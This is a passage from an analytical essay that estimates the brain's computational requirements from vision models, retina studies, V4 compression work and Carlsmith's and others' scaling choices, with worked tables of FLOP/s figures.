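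They checked this with another set of IT recordings and hundreds of networks from a public library. They measured accuracy on a version of ImageNet that allows several correct labels per photograph. Five people had labelled most of the same images. About 30% of the networks were as accurate as people, and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02, was the most accurate classifier in Volkov and colleagues' relabelling study, but it predicted IT only about as well as MobileNetV3, a 2019 network designed to run on phones. Among the more accurate half of the networks, neither the number of weights nor the number of layers explained which ones predicted IT better.

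Their third comparison was between the parts of a photograph that people and networks use to recognise it. People marked the parts they considered most telling, and the researchers calculated which pixels most affected each network's answer. Agreement was highest for a ResNet trained to resist adversarial changes and much lower for more accurate networks. A network can confuse the same objects as people do while relying on different parts of the photograph, so this result is compatible with the steady rise in behavioural alignment.

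The evidence for a decline is weaker than the evidence for a plateau. Linsley and colleagues compared published networks, which differ in many ways besides accuracy, and Gokce and Schrimpf saw no general decline when they controlled the training. The scoring method might also contribute to the apparent decline. Brain-Score's standard procedure first reduces each layer to the 1,000 combinations of features that vary most between images. If many of a large network's combinations reflect differences that IT is not sensitive to, such as those between breeds of terrier, the reduction could discard features that would have predicted IT well. The score would then fall even though the network still contained the information.

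Linsley and colleagues also found that training networks to rely on the features people had marked improved the match and made the networks better at predicting IT. As with texture and shape, the improvement came from different training, which does not increase the FLOP per image.

### Compressing a model of V4

All of these networks were trained on a visual task before being used to predict neural responses, so their size mostly reflects what the task requires. Cowley, Stan and colleagues (2026), in *Compact deep neural network models of the visual cortex*, looked instead for the smallest network that could predict a given neuron's responses. They first built a model of macaque V4 with 60 million weights, then compressed it into models with about 12,000 weights each, 5,000 times fewer, and comparable accuracy.

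*Compact deep neural network models of visual cortex*, a 2023 preprint of the study by Cowley, Stan and colleagues, describes recordings from three monkeys, with about 50 neurons and 2,000 images in a typical session. The large model passed each image through the early and middle layers of ResNet-50 and then through an ensemble, a group of small networks that started from different random weights. Averaging the networks' predictions cancelled many of their individual mistakes.

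The experiment ran in a closed loop, so the model's results determined what the monkeys saw next. After each round of training, the researchers searched 500,000 photographs for those on which the members of the ensemble disagreed most. The model can't yet predict how the neurons will respond to these images, so recording the responses is especially informative. The researchers also showed "gaudy" images, ordinary photographs with every colour value pushed to its minimum or maximum. After 44 sessions, the model explained 60% of the explainable variance in the median neuron of new sessions, compared with 45% for a linear map from ResNet-50.

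To compress the model, the researchers used it to predict responses to 12 million photographs. For each neuron, they trained a separate five-layer network with 100 filters per layer to reproduce these predictions, then removed the filters that contributed least until accuracy had dropped by 5%. The compact models had a median of 164 filters and explained 55% of the explainable variance, less than the large model but more than ResNet-50.

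They also tested the compact models on images chosen to produce extreme responses. The photographs that a model ranked highest for its neuron drove the real neuron about 2.4 times as strongly as random photographs did. Small changes to a picture, calculated from the model, raised the responses by 84% on average or lowered them by 33%. A model that had only learned patterns specific to ordinary photographs would be unlikely to pass this test.

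The compact models are small enough for a person to follow. In one that responds to small dots, four filters in the third layer each detect one corner of a dot, and two others detect long edges and inhibit the response. The four corner signals from a small dot fall in the same place and add up. The corners of a large dot are too far apart for this, and its long edges trigger the inhibition.

In the published study, Cowley and colleagues also report strong compression for V1 and IT. The IT result is more surprising because IT neurons respond to complex objects. But each compact model predicts only one neuron, so a model of a neuron that prefers faces doesn't have to recognise chairs.

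The size of a predictive network is therefore poor evidence of how much a neuron computes. Much of the large model's size made up for a shortage of recordings. When the researchers trained the five-layer network directly on the recordings, it explained only 11% of the explainable variance, so they needed the large model to find the small ones. Someone who had tried only small networks would have wrongly concluded that V4 neurons require large ones. But the compact models still leave 45% unexplained, and they predict only one spike count per still image, not how the response changes over time.

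### From one compact model to a whole area

A convolutional network applies each of its weights at many positions in the image, so a network with fewer weights may still perform most of the original operations. A 5,000-fold reduction in weights therefore doesn't show that V4 needs 5,000 times less computation than people thought.

The following example uses the preprint's image size, filter size and median number of filters. The division of the filters among layers and the resolution of each layer are assumptions. Suppose the first three layers have 50 filters each and the last two have seven each, 164 in total. In every layer after the first, extra weights combine the previous layer's outputs, and each filter covers 5 by 5 positions in one such combination. A final readout adds up the seven maps from the last layer.

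| Part of the model | Weights | Positions | FLOP per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 3,750 | 112 × 112 | 9.4e7 |
| Layer 2 | 3,750 | 56 × 56 | 2.4e7 |
| Layer 3 | 3,750 | 28 × 28 | 5.9e6 |
| Layers 4 and 5 | 749 | 28 × 28 | 1.2e6 |
| Readout | 791 | Whole map | 1.1e4 |

The model has about 12,800 weights, close to the 12,000 that the reported compression implies, and needs about 1.2e8 FLOP per image. EfficientNet-B2 has hundreds of times as many weights but uses only about eight times as much compute to classify a photograph.

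The large model also predicted all the neurons at once, while each compact model predicts only one. If the large model used each of its 60 million weights at 196 positions, it would need about 2.4e10 FLOP per image. Running a separate compact model for each neuron would then take more computation than the large model they were meant to simplify once there were more than about 190 neurons.

The size of the model needed for an entire area therefore depends on how much of the model its neurons can share, as it did for the retina's ganglion cells. Cowley and colleagues tested this by training a model in which all of the more than 200 neurons in their test sessions shared the first three layers. With only ten filters in each shared layer, the model predicted responses better than the linear map from ResNet-50 did, and adding filters beyond about 50 helped little. The later layers differed greatly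 from neuron to neuron.

Suppose an area has 100 million neurons, 100 patches of the model's size cover the visual field, and the machine processes ten images a second. All three numbers are illustrative. The computation needed is:

| What the neurons share | Layers 1 to 3 | Later layers and readout | Total FLOP/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.2e17 | 1.2e15 | 1.2e17 |
| Layers 1 to 3 | 1.2e11 | 1.2e15 | 1.2e15 |
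| Layers 1 to 3, and layers 4 and 5 within each of 1,000 types of neuron | 1.2e11 | 1.2e13 | 1.2e13 |

Sharing the early layers lowers the total by a factor of 100. Almost all of the remaining computation is in the parts specific to individual neurons, so making the early layers more efficient would hardly reduce the total further. If the area needed 500 shared filters per layer instead of 50, the total in the middle row would rise about fivefold, mostly because each neuron's fourth layer would have ten times as many inputs.

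The last row assumes that neurons come in types that apply the same late filters at different places, as ganglion cells do. The V4 recordings don't support this directly, since the models of different neurons gave quite different outputs, but a sample of a few hundred neurons could easily miss types that repeat across the visual field. The anatomy offers some support for a low total, because a real V4 neuron adds up signals from other neurons rather than running two private layers. If each of the 100 million V4 neurons had 1,000 to 10,000 inputs and updated ten times a second, a simple network of them would need 2e12 to 2e13 FLOP/s.

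Each compact model is smaller than EfficientNet-B2, but even the lowest total in the table is about 1,000 times what EfficientNet-B2 needs to classify ten photographs a second. As in V1, the difference comes from requiring an output for every neuron. Researchers could narrow the table's range by fitting one shared model to many thousands of V4 neurons, which would show whether the number of different late filters levels off, as the number of early filters did, or keeps growing with the number of neurons.

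## How each choice moves the whole-brain estimate

Requiring an output for every neuron made the tasks of V1 and V4 take at least about 1,000 times as much computation as labelling photographs. The whole-brain formula only multiplies and divides, so the whole-brain estimate rises by the same factor. Doubling S or the machine's FLOP/s, or halving f, doubles the estimate. We can therefore compare the choices by changing one at a time.

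### The retina's job, with the scaling factor fixed

The brain has about 1e11 neurons. The retina has about 1e8 if one includes the photoreceptors and a few tens of millions if one doesn't, which Carlsmith rounds to a scaling factor of 1e3 to 1e4. With that range fixed, the whole-brain estimate depends only on what the machine has to do:

| What the machine has to do | FLOP/s for the retina | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
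|---|---|---|
| Detect edges and motion | 1e9 | 1e12 to 1e13 |
| Perform the known functions, using simple circuit models | 5e10 | 5e13 to 5e14 |
| Run one simple unit for every retinal cell | 1e12 | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| Predict recorded spikes, using the convolutional network | 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 |
| Predict recorded spikes, using the recurrent network | 1e14 | 1e17 to 1e18 |

Changing the task from detecting edges and motion to predicting spikes raises the estimate by four to five orders of magnitude. Probably only about three of these reflect a harder task. A model of the retina with a unit for every cell should be able to perform all the known functions, and it needs about 1e12 FLOP/s. The rest of the increase may come from the design of the two networks.

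Carlsmith also found the size of the gap somewhat surprising. Barak Pearlmutter, a computer scientist he consulted, expected Moravec's figures for robot vision to be accurate. If they are, the functions Moravec left out would have to take at least 10,000 times as much computation as the ones he included.

### Scaling by mass, volume, synapses or energy

The second choice is how to measure the size of the brain relative to the retina. Carlsmith gives these figures:

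| Basis for S | S | Edges and motion | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons | 1e3 to 1e4 | 1e12 to 1e13 | 1e16 to 1e17 | 1e17 to 1e18 |
| Energy use | 4e3 | 4e12 | 4e16 | 4e17 |
| Mass or volume | 4e3 to 1e5 | 4e12 to 1e14 | 4e16 to 1e18 | 4e17 to 1e19 |
| Synapses | 1e5 to 1e6 | 1e14 to 1e15 | 1e18 to 1e19 | 1e19 to 1e20 |

The whole-brain estimate ranges from 1e12 to 1e20 FLOP/s. The choice of job accounts for five of these eight powers of ten, and the choice of S accounts for the other three. In 2020 hardware, the range runs from a hundredth of one V100 graphics processor to a million V100s, and a million would have cost about $10 billion.

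The range for mass and volume is wide mainly because the sources disagree about the size of the retina, a disagreement that better measurements would settle. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and puts its weight at 0.02 grams. A 1,500-gram brain is 75,000 times as heavy as that, which he rounds to 100,000. The engineer Rahul Sarpeshkar gives an area of 25 square centimetres and a weight of 0.4 grams, which makes the brain only about 4,000 times as heavy as the retina.

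Choosing whether to scale by volume or by neuron count is harder because it depends on how much computation an average neuron does. Moravec allows 10 instructions per second for each neuron in the retina. Scaling by volume gives him 1e14 for the brain, or 1,000 for each of its 1e11 neurons, so he implicitly assumes that the average brain neuron does 100 times as much as a retinal one. He acknowledges that even 1,000 is probably too few to simulate a neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed spikes a second. His figure is for efficient programs that imitate the combined behavior of groups of about a thousand neurons, so he applies a loose match criterion to the rest of the brain as well as to the retina.

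Scaling by synapses makes most sense when the estimator also calculated the retina's computation per synapse, as Sarpeshkar did. He assumed at least one multiplication per synapse, 12 times a second, or about 1e10 FLOP/s for the retina's roughly 1e9 synapses. At the same rate per synapse, the brain's 1e14 to 1e15 synapses give 1e15 to 1e16 FLOP/s.

The recurrent network's computation has no such connection to synapses, and multiplying it by 1e6 gives an implausible 1e20 FLOP/s for the whole brain. Carlsmith estimates that the brain's synapses receive at most about 1e15 spikes per second in total. At 1e20 FLOP/s, the brain would use at least 100,000 FLOP for each spike arriving at a synapse, whereas Carlsmith mostly allows 1 to 100.

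The retina might be a poor sample of the brain whatever the basis for scaling, but several retina experts were fairly sympathetic to scaling up from it. Markus Meister said that the retina was not particularly simple compared with other neural circuits, and that it probably has about a hundred cell types.

### The visual cortex, one choice at a time

For the visual cortex, a convenient starting point is EfficientNet-B2 classifying ten photographs a second, which takes 1e10 FLOP/s. Suppose it does 1% of V1's job, so f is 0.01, and V1 has 0.3% of the brain's neurons, so S is about 333. The whole-brain estimate is then 3e14 FLOP/s. Each row below changes one of these assumptions:

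| Choice | New value | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| f | 1 | 3e12 |
| f | 0.1 | 3e13 |
| f | 0.001 | 3e15 |
| Required accuracy | 10 times the compute | 3e15 |
| Required accuracy | 100 times the compute | 3e16 |
| Required accuracy | 1,000 times the compute | 3e17 |
| Update rate | 50 a second | 2e15 |
| Update rate | 1,000 a second | 3e16 |
| V1's share of neurons | 3% | 3e13 |
| Basis for S | Volume (V1 is 1% of the brain) | 1e14 |

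The basis for S matters much less here than it did for the retina. Switching from neurons to volume changes the estimate by only a factor of about three.

The three accuracy factors are Carlsmith's. The factor of 10 allows for larger images, because a typical classifier takes in about 150,000 values while the optic nerve carries signals from about a million ganglion cells. The factor of 100 is roughly how much more computation BiT-L uses than EfficientNet-B2. BiT-L is a large classifier that performs better on unfamiliar photographs, with 80% top-5 accuracy on ObjectNet, the set of household objects at odd angles. Carlsmith gets the factor of 1,000 by multiplying by another 10 for further improvements, and he says he more or less made up that 10.

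The evidence on accuracy could support a higher factor, since CoAtNet-7 uses 2,600 times as much computation per image as EfficientNet-B2. It could also support a lower one, since retraining made a network rely more on shape, as people do, without increasing the FLOP per image.

Multiplying the compute to correct for a classifier's lower accuracy can also conflict with the choice of f. Suppose all of V1's work takes 1e13 FLOP/s and a classifier performs its part with 1e10, so f is 0.001. If recognising objects as well as people do takes 1e11, the total rises by less than 1% and f should rise to about 0.01, so the whole-brain estimate hardly changes. Someone who multiplies the compute by ten and leaves f at 0.001 is assuming that everything else V1 does also takes ten times as much. That assumption is reasonable if f is based on brain data, such as the share of spikes that go to recognition,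 but it is a mistake if f comes from adding up the computation needed for each function.

Carlsmith varies f and the required accuracy together:

| Estimate | Share of the visual cortex's capacity | Compute, relative to EfficientNet-B2 | FLOP/s for the whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 10% | 10 times | 1e13 to 1e14 |
| Middle | 1% | 100 times | 1e15 to 1e16 |
| High | 0.3% (1% of V1) | 1,000 times | 3e16 to 3e17 |

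The tenfold range within each row comes from the uncertain number of neurons. The share changes by a factor of 33 and the compute by a factor of 100 between the low and high estimates, so much of the difference between them comes from the invented part of the accuracy factor. Combining the highest share with the greatest compute gives 1e15 to 1e16, the same as the middle estimate.

*Estimating Brain-Equivalent Compute from Image Recognition Algorithms*, the forum post that matches CoAtNet-7 to V1, uses a much larger classifier but no coverage fraction. At ten images a second, the classifier needs 2.6e13 FLOP/s. Scaling this to the whole brain gives about 9e15 FLOP/s by neuron count or 2.6e15 by volume. The post calls the comparison with V1 alone conservative because it leaves out processes that current algorithms don't cover. But V1 also does things that a classifier doesn't, and a coverage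 fraction f of 0.01 would raise the neuron-based estimate to 9e17 FLOP/s.

Requiring a prediction for each V1 neuron instead of a label also raises the whole-brain estimate, by three to four orders of magnitude, slightly less than the same change does in the retina. The V1 model built on VGG-19 needs between 1.1e13 and 1.4e14 FLOP/s to produce an output for every neuron, which scales up to between 4e15 and 5e16 FLOP/s for the whole brain. A classifier with an f of 1 gives 3e12 FLOP/s. The V1 model still explains only about half of the explainable variance.

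Estimating the compute for each missing function separately gives a lower figure. In the earlier example with ten visual functions, one of them as compute-intensive as object detection, the visual cortex needed about 3e12 FLOP/s. The whole visual cortex has 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, so the brain would need 3e13 to 3e14 FLOP/s. However, most of the compute figures in that example are invented.

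### Estimates from hearing and language

Carlsmith also lists functional estimates based on other abilities, though he didn't check them. Two are by Eric Drexler, an engineer who writes about advanced technology, and the third is by the inventor Ray Kurzweil:

| Task | FLOP/s or calculations per second | Assumed share of the brain | Whole brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribing speech | 1e9 | At least 0.1% | 1e12 |
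| Translating a sentence every second | 1e11 | 1% | 1e13 |
| Locating sounds | 1e11 | 0.1% | 1e14 |

Kurzweil made another estimate from a simulation of part of the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps control movement. The simulation used 1e8 calculations a second for 1e4 neurons. At the same rate per neuron, the brain's 1e11 neurons would need 1e15 calculations a second.

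Drexler took his comparisons as evidence that 1e15 FLOP/s is enough for the whole brain, which is 1,000 times his total from speech and 100 times his total from translation. A wide margin is sensible, because each total depends on a guess about how much of the brain the task uses. If transcribing speech took 0.001% of the brain's capacity instead of 0.1%, the speech estimate would be 1e14 FLOP/s.

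### Upper and lower bounds

If a machine did everything the retina does, its FLOP/s would be an upper bound on the minimum that the retina's job requires, since a better program might need less. No machine has met this standard. The convolutional network explains about 61% of the explainable variance on one kind of film, so even its 1e13 FLOP/s isn't proven to be enough.

An edge detector or an image classifier does only part of a region's job, so its FLOP/s give neither an upper nor a lower bound for the whole region. They may be too few because the program lacks the region's other functions, or more than the region needs if the program is inefficient enough. The minimum FLOP/s needed for that part of the job would be a lower bound for the whole region, but we can't determine that minimum by running one program.

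Predicting spikes can require more computation than performing the task, because the predictions must match details that the rest of the brain may ignore. In 2020, David Beniaguev and colleagues trained a network to reproduce a detailed simulation of a single cortical neuron. Carlsmith calculates that giving each of the brain's 1e11 neurons a network of that size would take 1e21 FLOP/s. He takes this as a sign that either the networks are bigger than necessary or simpler models leave out some real complexity.

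*Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026) plots the computation used by TRIBE v2, a model that predicts fMRI responses across the brain, beside that used by brain simulations, but warns that the two are not doing equivalent tasks. TRIBE v2 converts a stimulus into predicted scans, while a simulation has to keep a neural system running by itself. TRIBE v2's plotted total also leaves out the computation needed to extract features from the stimulus. A low total for TRIBE v2 is therefore no evidence that the brain's task takes little computation.

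True lower bounds are scarce, but we can get one for the retina by counting operations. An addition or multiplication combines two numbers into one, so a program that turns 100 million photoreceptor signals into a million outputs, with every signal affecting some output, needs at least 99 million operations. If it processes every signal afresh ten times a second, it needs at least about 1e9 operations per second, so Moravec's estimate of 1e9 is close to the minimum for such a program. Nobody has a comparable bound for recognising objects or for the whole brain.

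The brain's energy supply suggests an upper bound that doesn't depend on any particular region. According to Landauer's principle, erasing one bit of information releases at least about 3e-21 joules of heat at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7e21 bits a second. If one FLOP is enough to replace whatever the brain does with each erased bit, 7e21 FLOP/s would be enough for the whole brain.

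That last step is an assumption, because a computation can in principle erase very few bits. Carlsmith is more persuaded by the fact that the brain's parts use far more energy than the theoretical minimum. Each second, the brain breaks down at most about 2e20 molecules of ATP, the chemical that powers cells. Paul Christiano was very confident that the brain needs at least ten of these molecules to do as much useful computation as one FLOP, which would limit the requirement to 2e19 FLOP/s. That limit would rule out the highest estimates from the retina, all of which fall within the 7e21 limit.

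### Carlsmith's weighting of the functional method

Carlsmith puts the most trust in estimates that start from the brain's signalling. He multiplies 1e13 to 1e15 spikes arriving at synapses each second by 1 to 100 FLOP per spike, which gives his range of 1e13 to 1e17 FLOP/s. The low end of 1 FLOP per spike covers the basic effect of one neuron on another, while the high end of 100 also allows for learning and more complicated processing inside each neuron.

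He uses the functional method mainly to check whether this range is much too low, and concludes from the visual cortex that it probably isn't. A total well above 1e17 would require assuming that EfficientNet-B2 uses only about a thousandth of the FLOP/s needed for 1% of what V1 does. He thinks this is unlikely, and takes that as weak evidence for his range.

The check is easy to pass, however. With an S of 333, EfficientNet-B2 gives a total between 1e13 and 1e17 for any f between about 1/30,000 and 1/3, so a total in that range is weak evidence for any particular f. Carlsmith's count for EfficientNet-B2 includes multiplications by zero, but his signalling estimates leave them out. The chip company Cerebras suggests that 50% to 98% of the multiplications in neural networks are wasted in this way. If that holds for EfficientNet-B2, its figure should be 2 to 50 times lower for a fair comparison.

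The retinal networks point to higher totals, 1e16 to 1e20 FLOP/s, but Carlsmith considers them even weaker evidence than those for the visual cortex. His probabilities for a program with a unit for every neuron reflect this. He gives about a 30% chance that such a program needs between 1e13 and 1e15 FLOP/s, 30% that it needs between 1e15 and 1e17, and 20% that it needs between 1e17 and 1e21.

This low weight seems right for the two spike-predicting networks. The retina model with one simple unit per cell gives 1e15 to 1e16, in the middle of his preferred range. That isn't independent support for the range, because assigning a fixed amount of computation to every cell and scaling up by the number of cells is almost the same as estimating directly from the brain's signalling.

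### What critics and later estimators chose

Commentators objected to Moravec's estimate as soon as he published it. Hanson (1998), in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, called the hypothesis provocative and said it had made him consider becoming much more hopeful about how soon AI would arrive. His main complaint was that Moravec hadn't anticipated or answered possible objections. In the same exchange, Anders Sandberg preferred counting neurons. This would lower S unless one also used his high-end figure of 1e12 neurons, which Carlsmith thinks is too large.

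Carlsmith's critics have sometimes overstated his estimates. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) describes his four methods as converging on about 1e15 to 1e21 FLOP/s. His preferred range starts a hundred times lower, at 1e13, and several of the individual estimates are also below 1e15. Moravec's retina figure gives as little as 1e12, and a comparison of how fast the brain and a V100 move information gives 1e14 or less. The paper's description makes 1e15 look like the minimum, but Carlsmith thought 1e15 was more likely than not to be enough.

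Later estimators have mostly counted neurons or synapses instead of starting from a machine that does one region's job. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) treats events at synapses as floating-point operations and adopts 1e16 FLOP/s. It reports that estimates in the literature range from 1e15 to 1e17 and says the question has no canonical answer. It uses the brain only as a unit for expressing large amounts of computation, and doesn't claim that 1e16 FLOP/s would reproduce a human mind. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) uses a similar unit to estimate how many digital minds could exist, and takes its value of 1e15 FLOP/s from Carlsmith.

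Counting neurons still requires deciding how often to update them. *High-performance neuromorphic computing architecture of brain* (2025) assumes 1,000 to 10,000 FLOP per neuron per update and 1,000 to 2,000 updates a second, the fastest rate at which a neuron could fire. For 86 billion neurons, the total is 8.6e16 to 1.7e18 FLOP/s. With the same FLOP per update but only ten updates a second, it would be 8.6e14 to 8.6e15 FLOP/s. The update rate alone changes the result by a factor of 100 to 200, much as it did for the classifier.

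*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025) sets a stricter criterion, requiring an emulation to reproduce the activity of individual neurons over time. Its simplified estimates suggest that emulating a human brain would take a large cluster of processors, but no more than the largest AI systems, such as xAI's Colossus, can provide. It also cites a human-scale model that ran on 14,000 graphics processors in 2024. These estimates don't require a choice of f, because the machine copies every neuron whether or not its function is known, but they may include a great deal of computation that the brain's tasks don't need.
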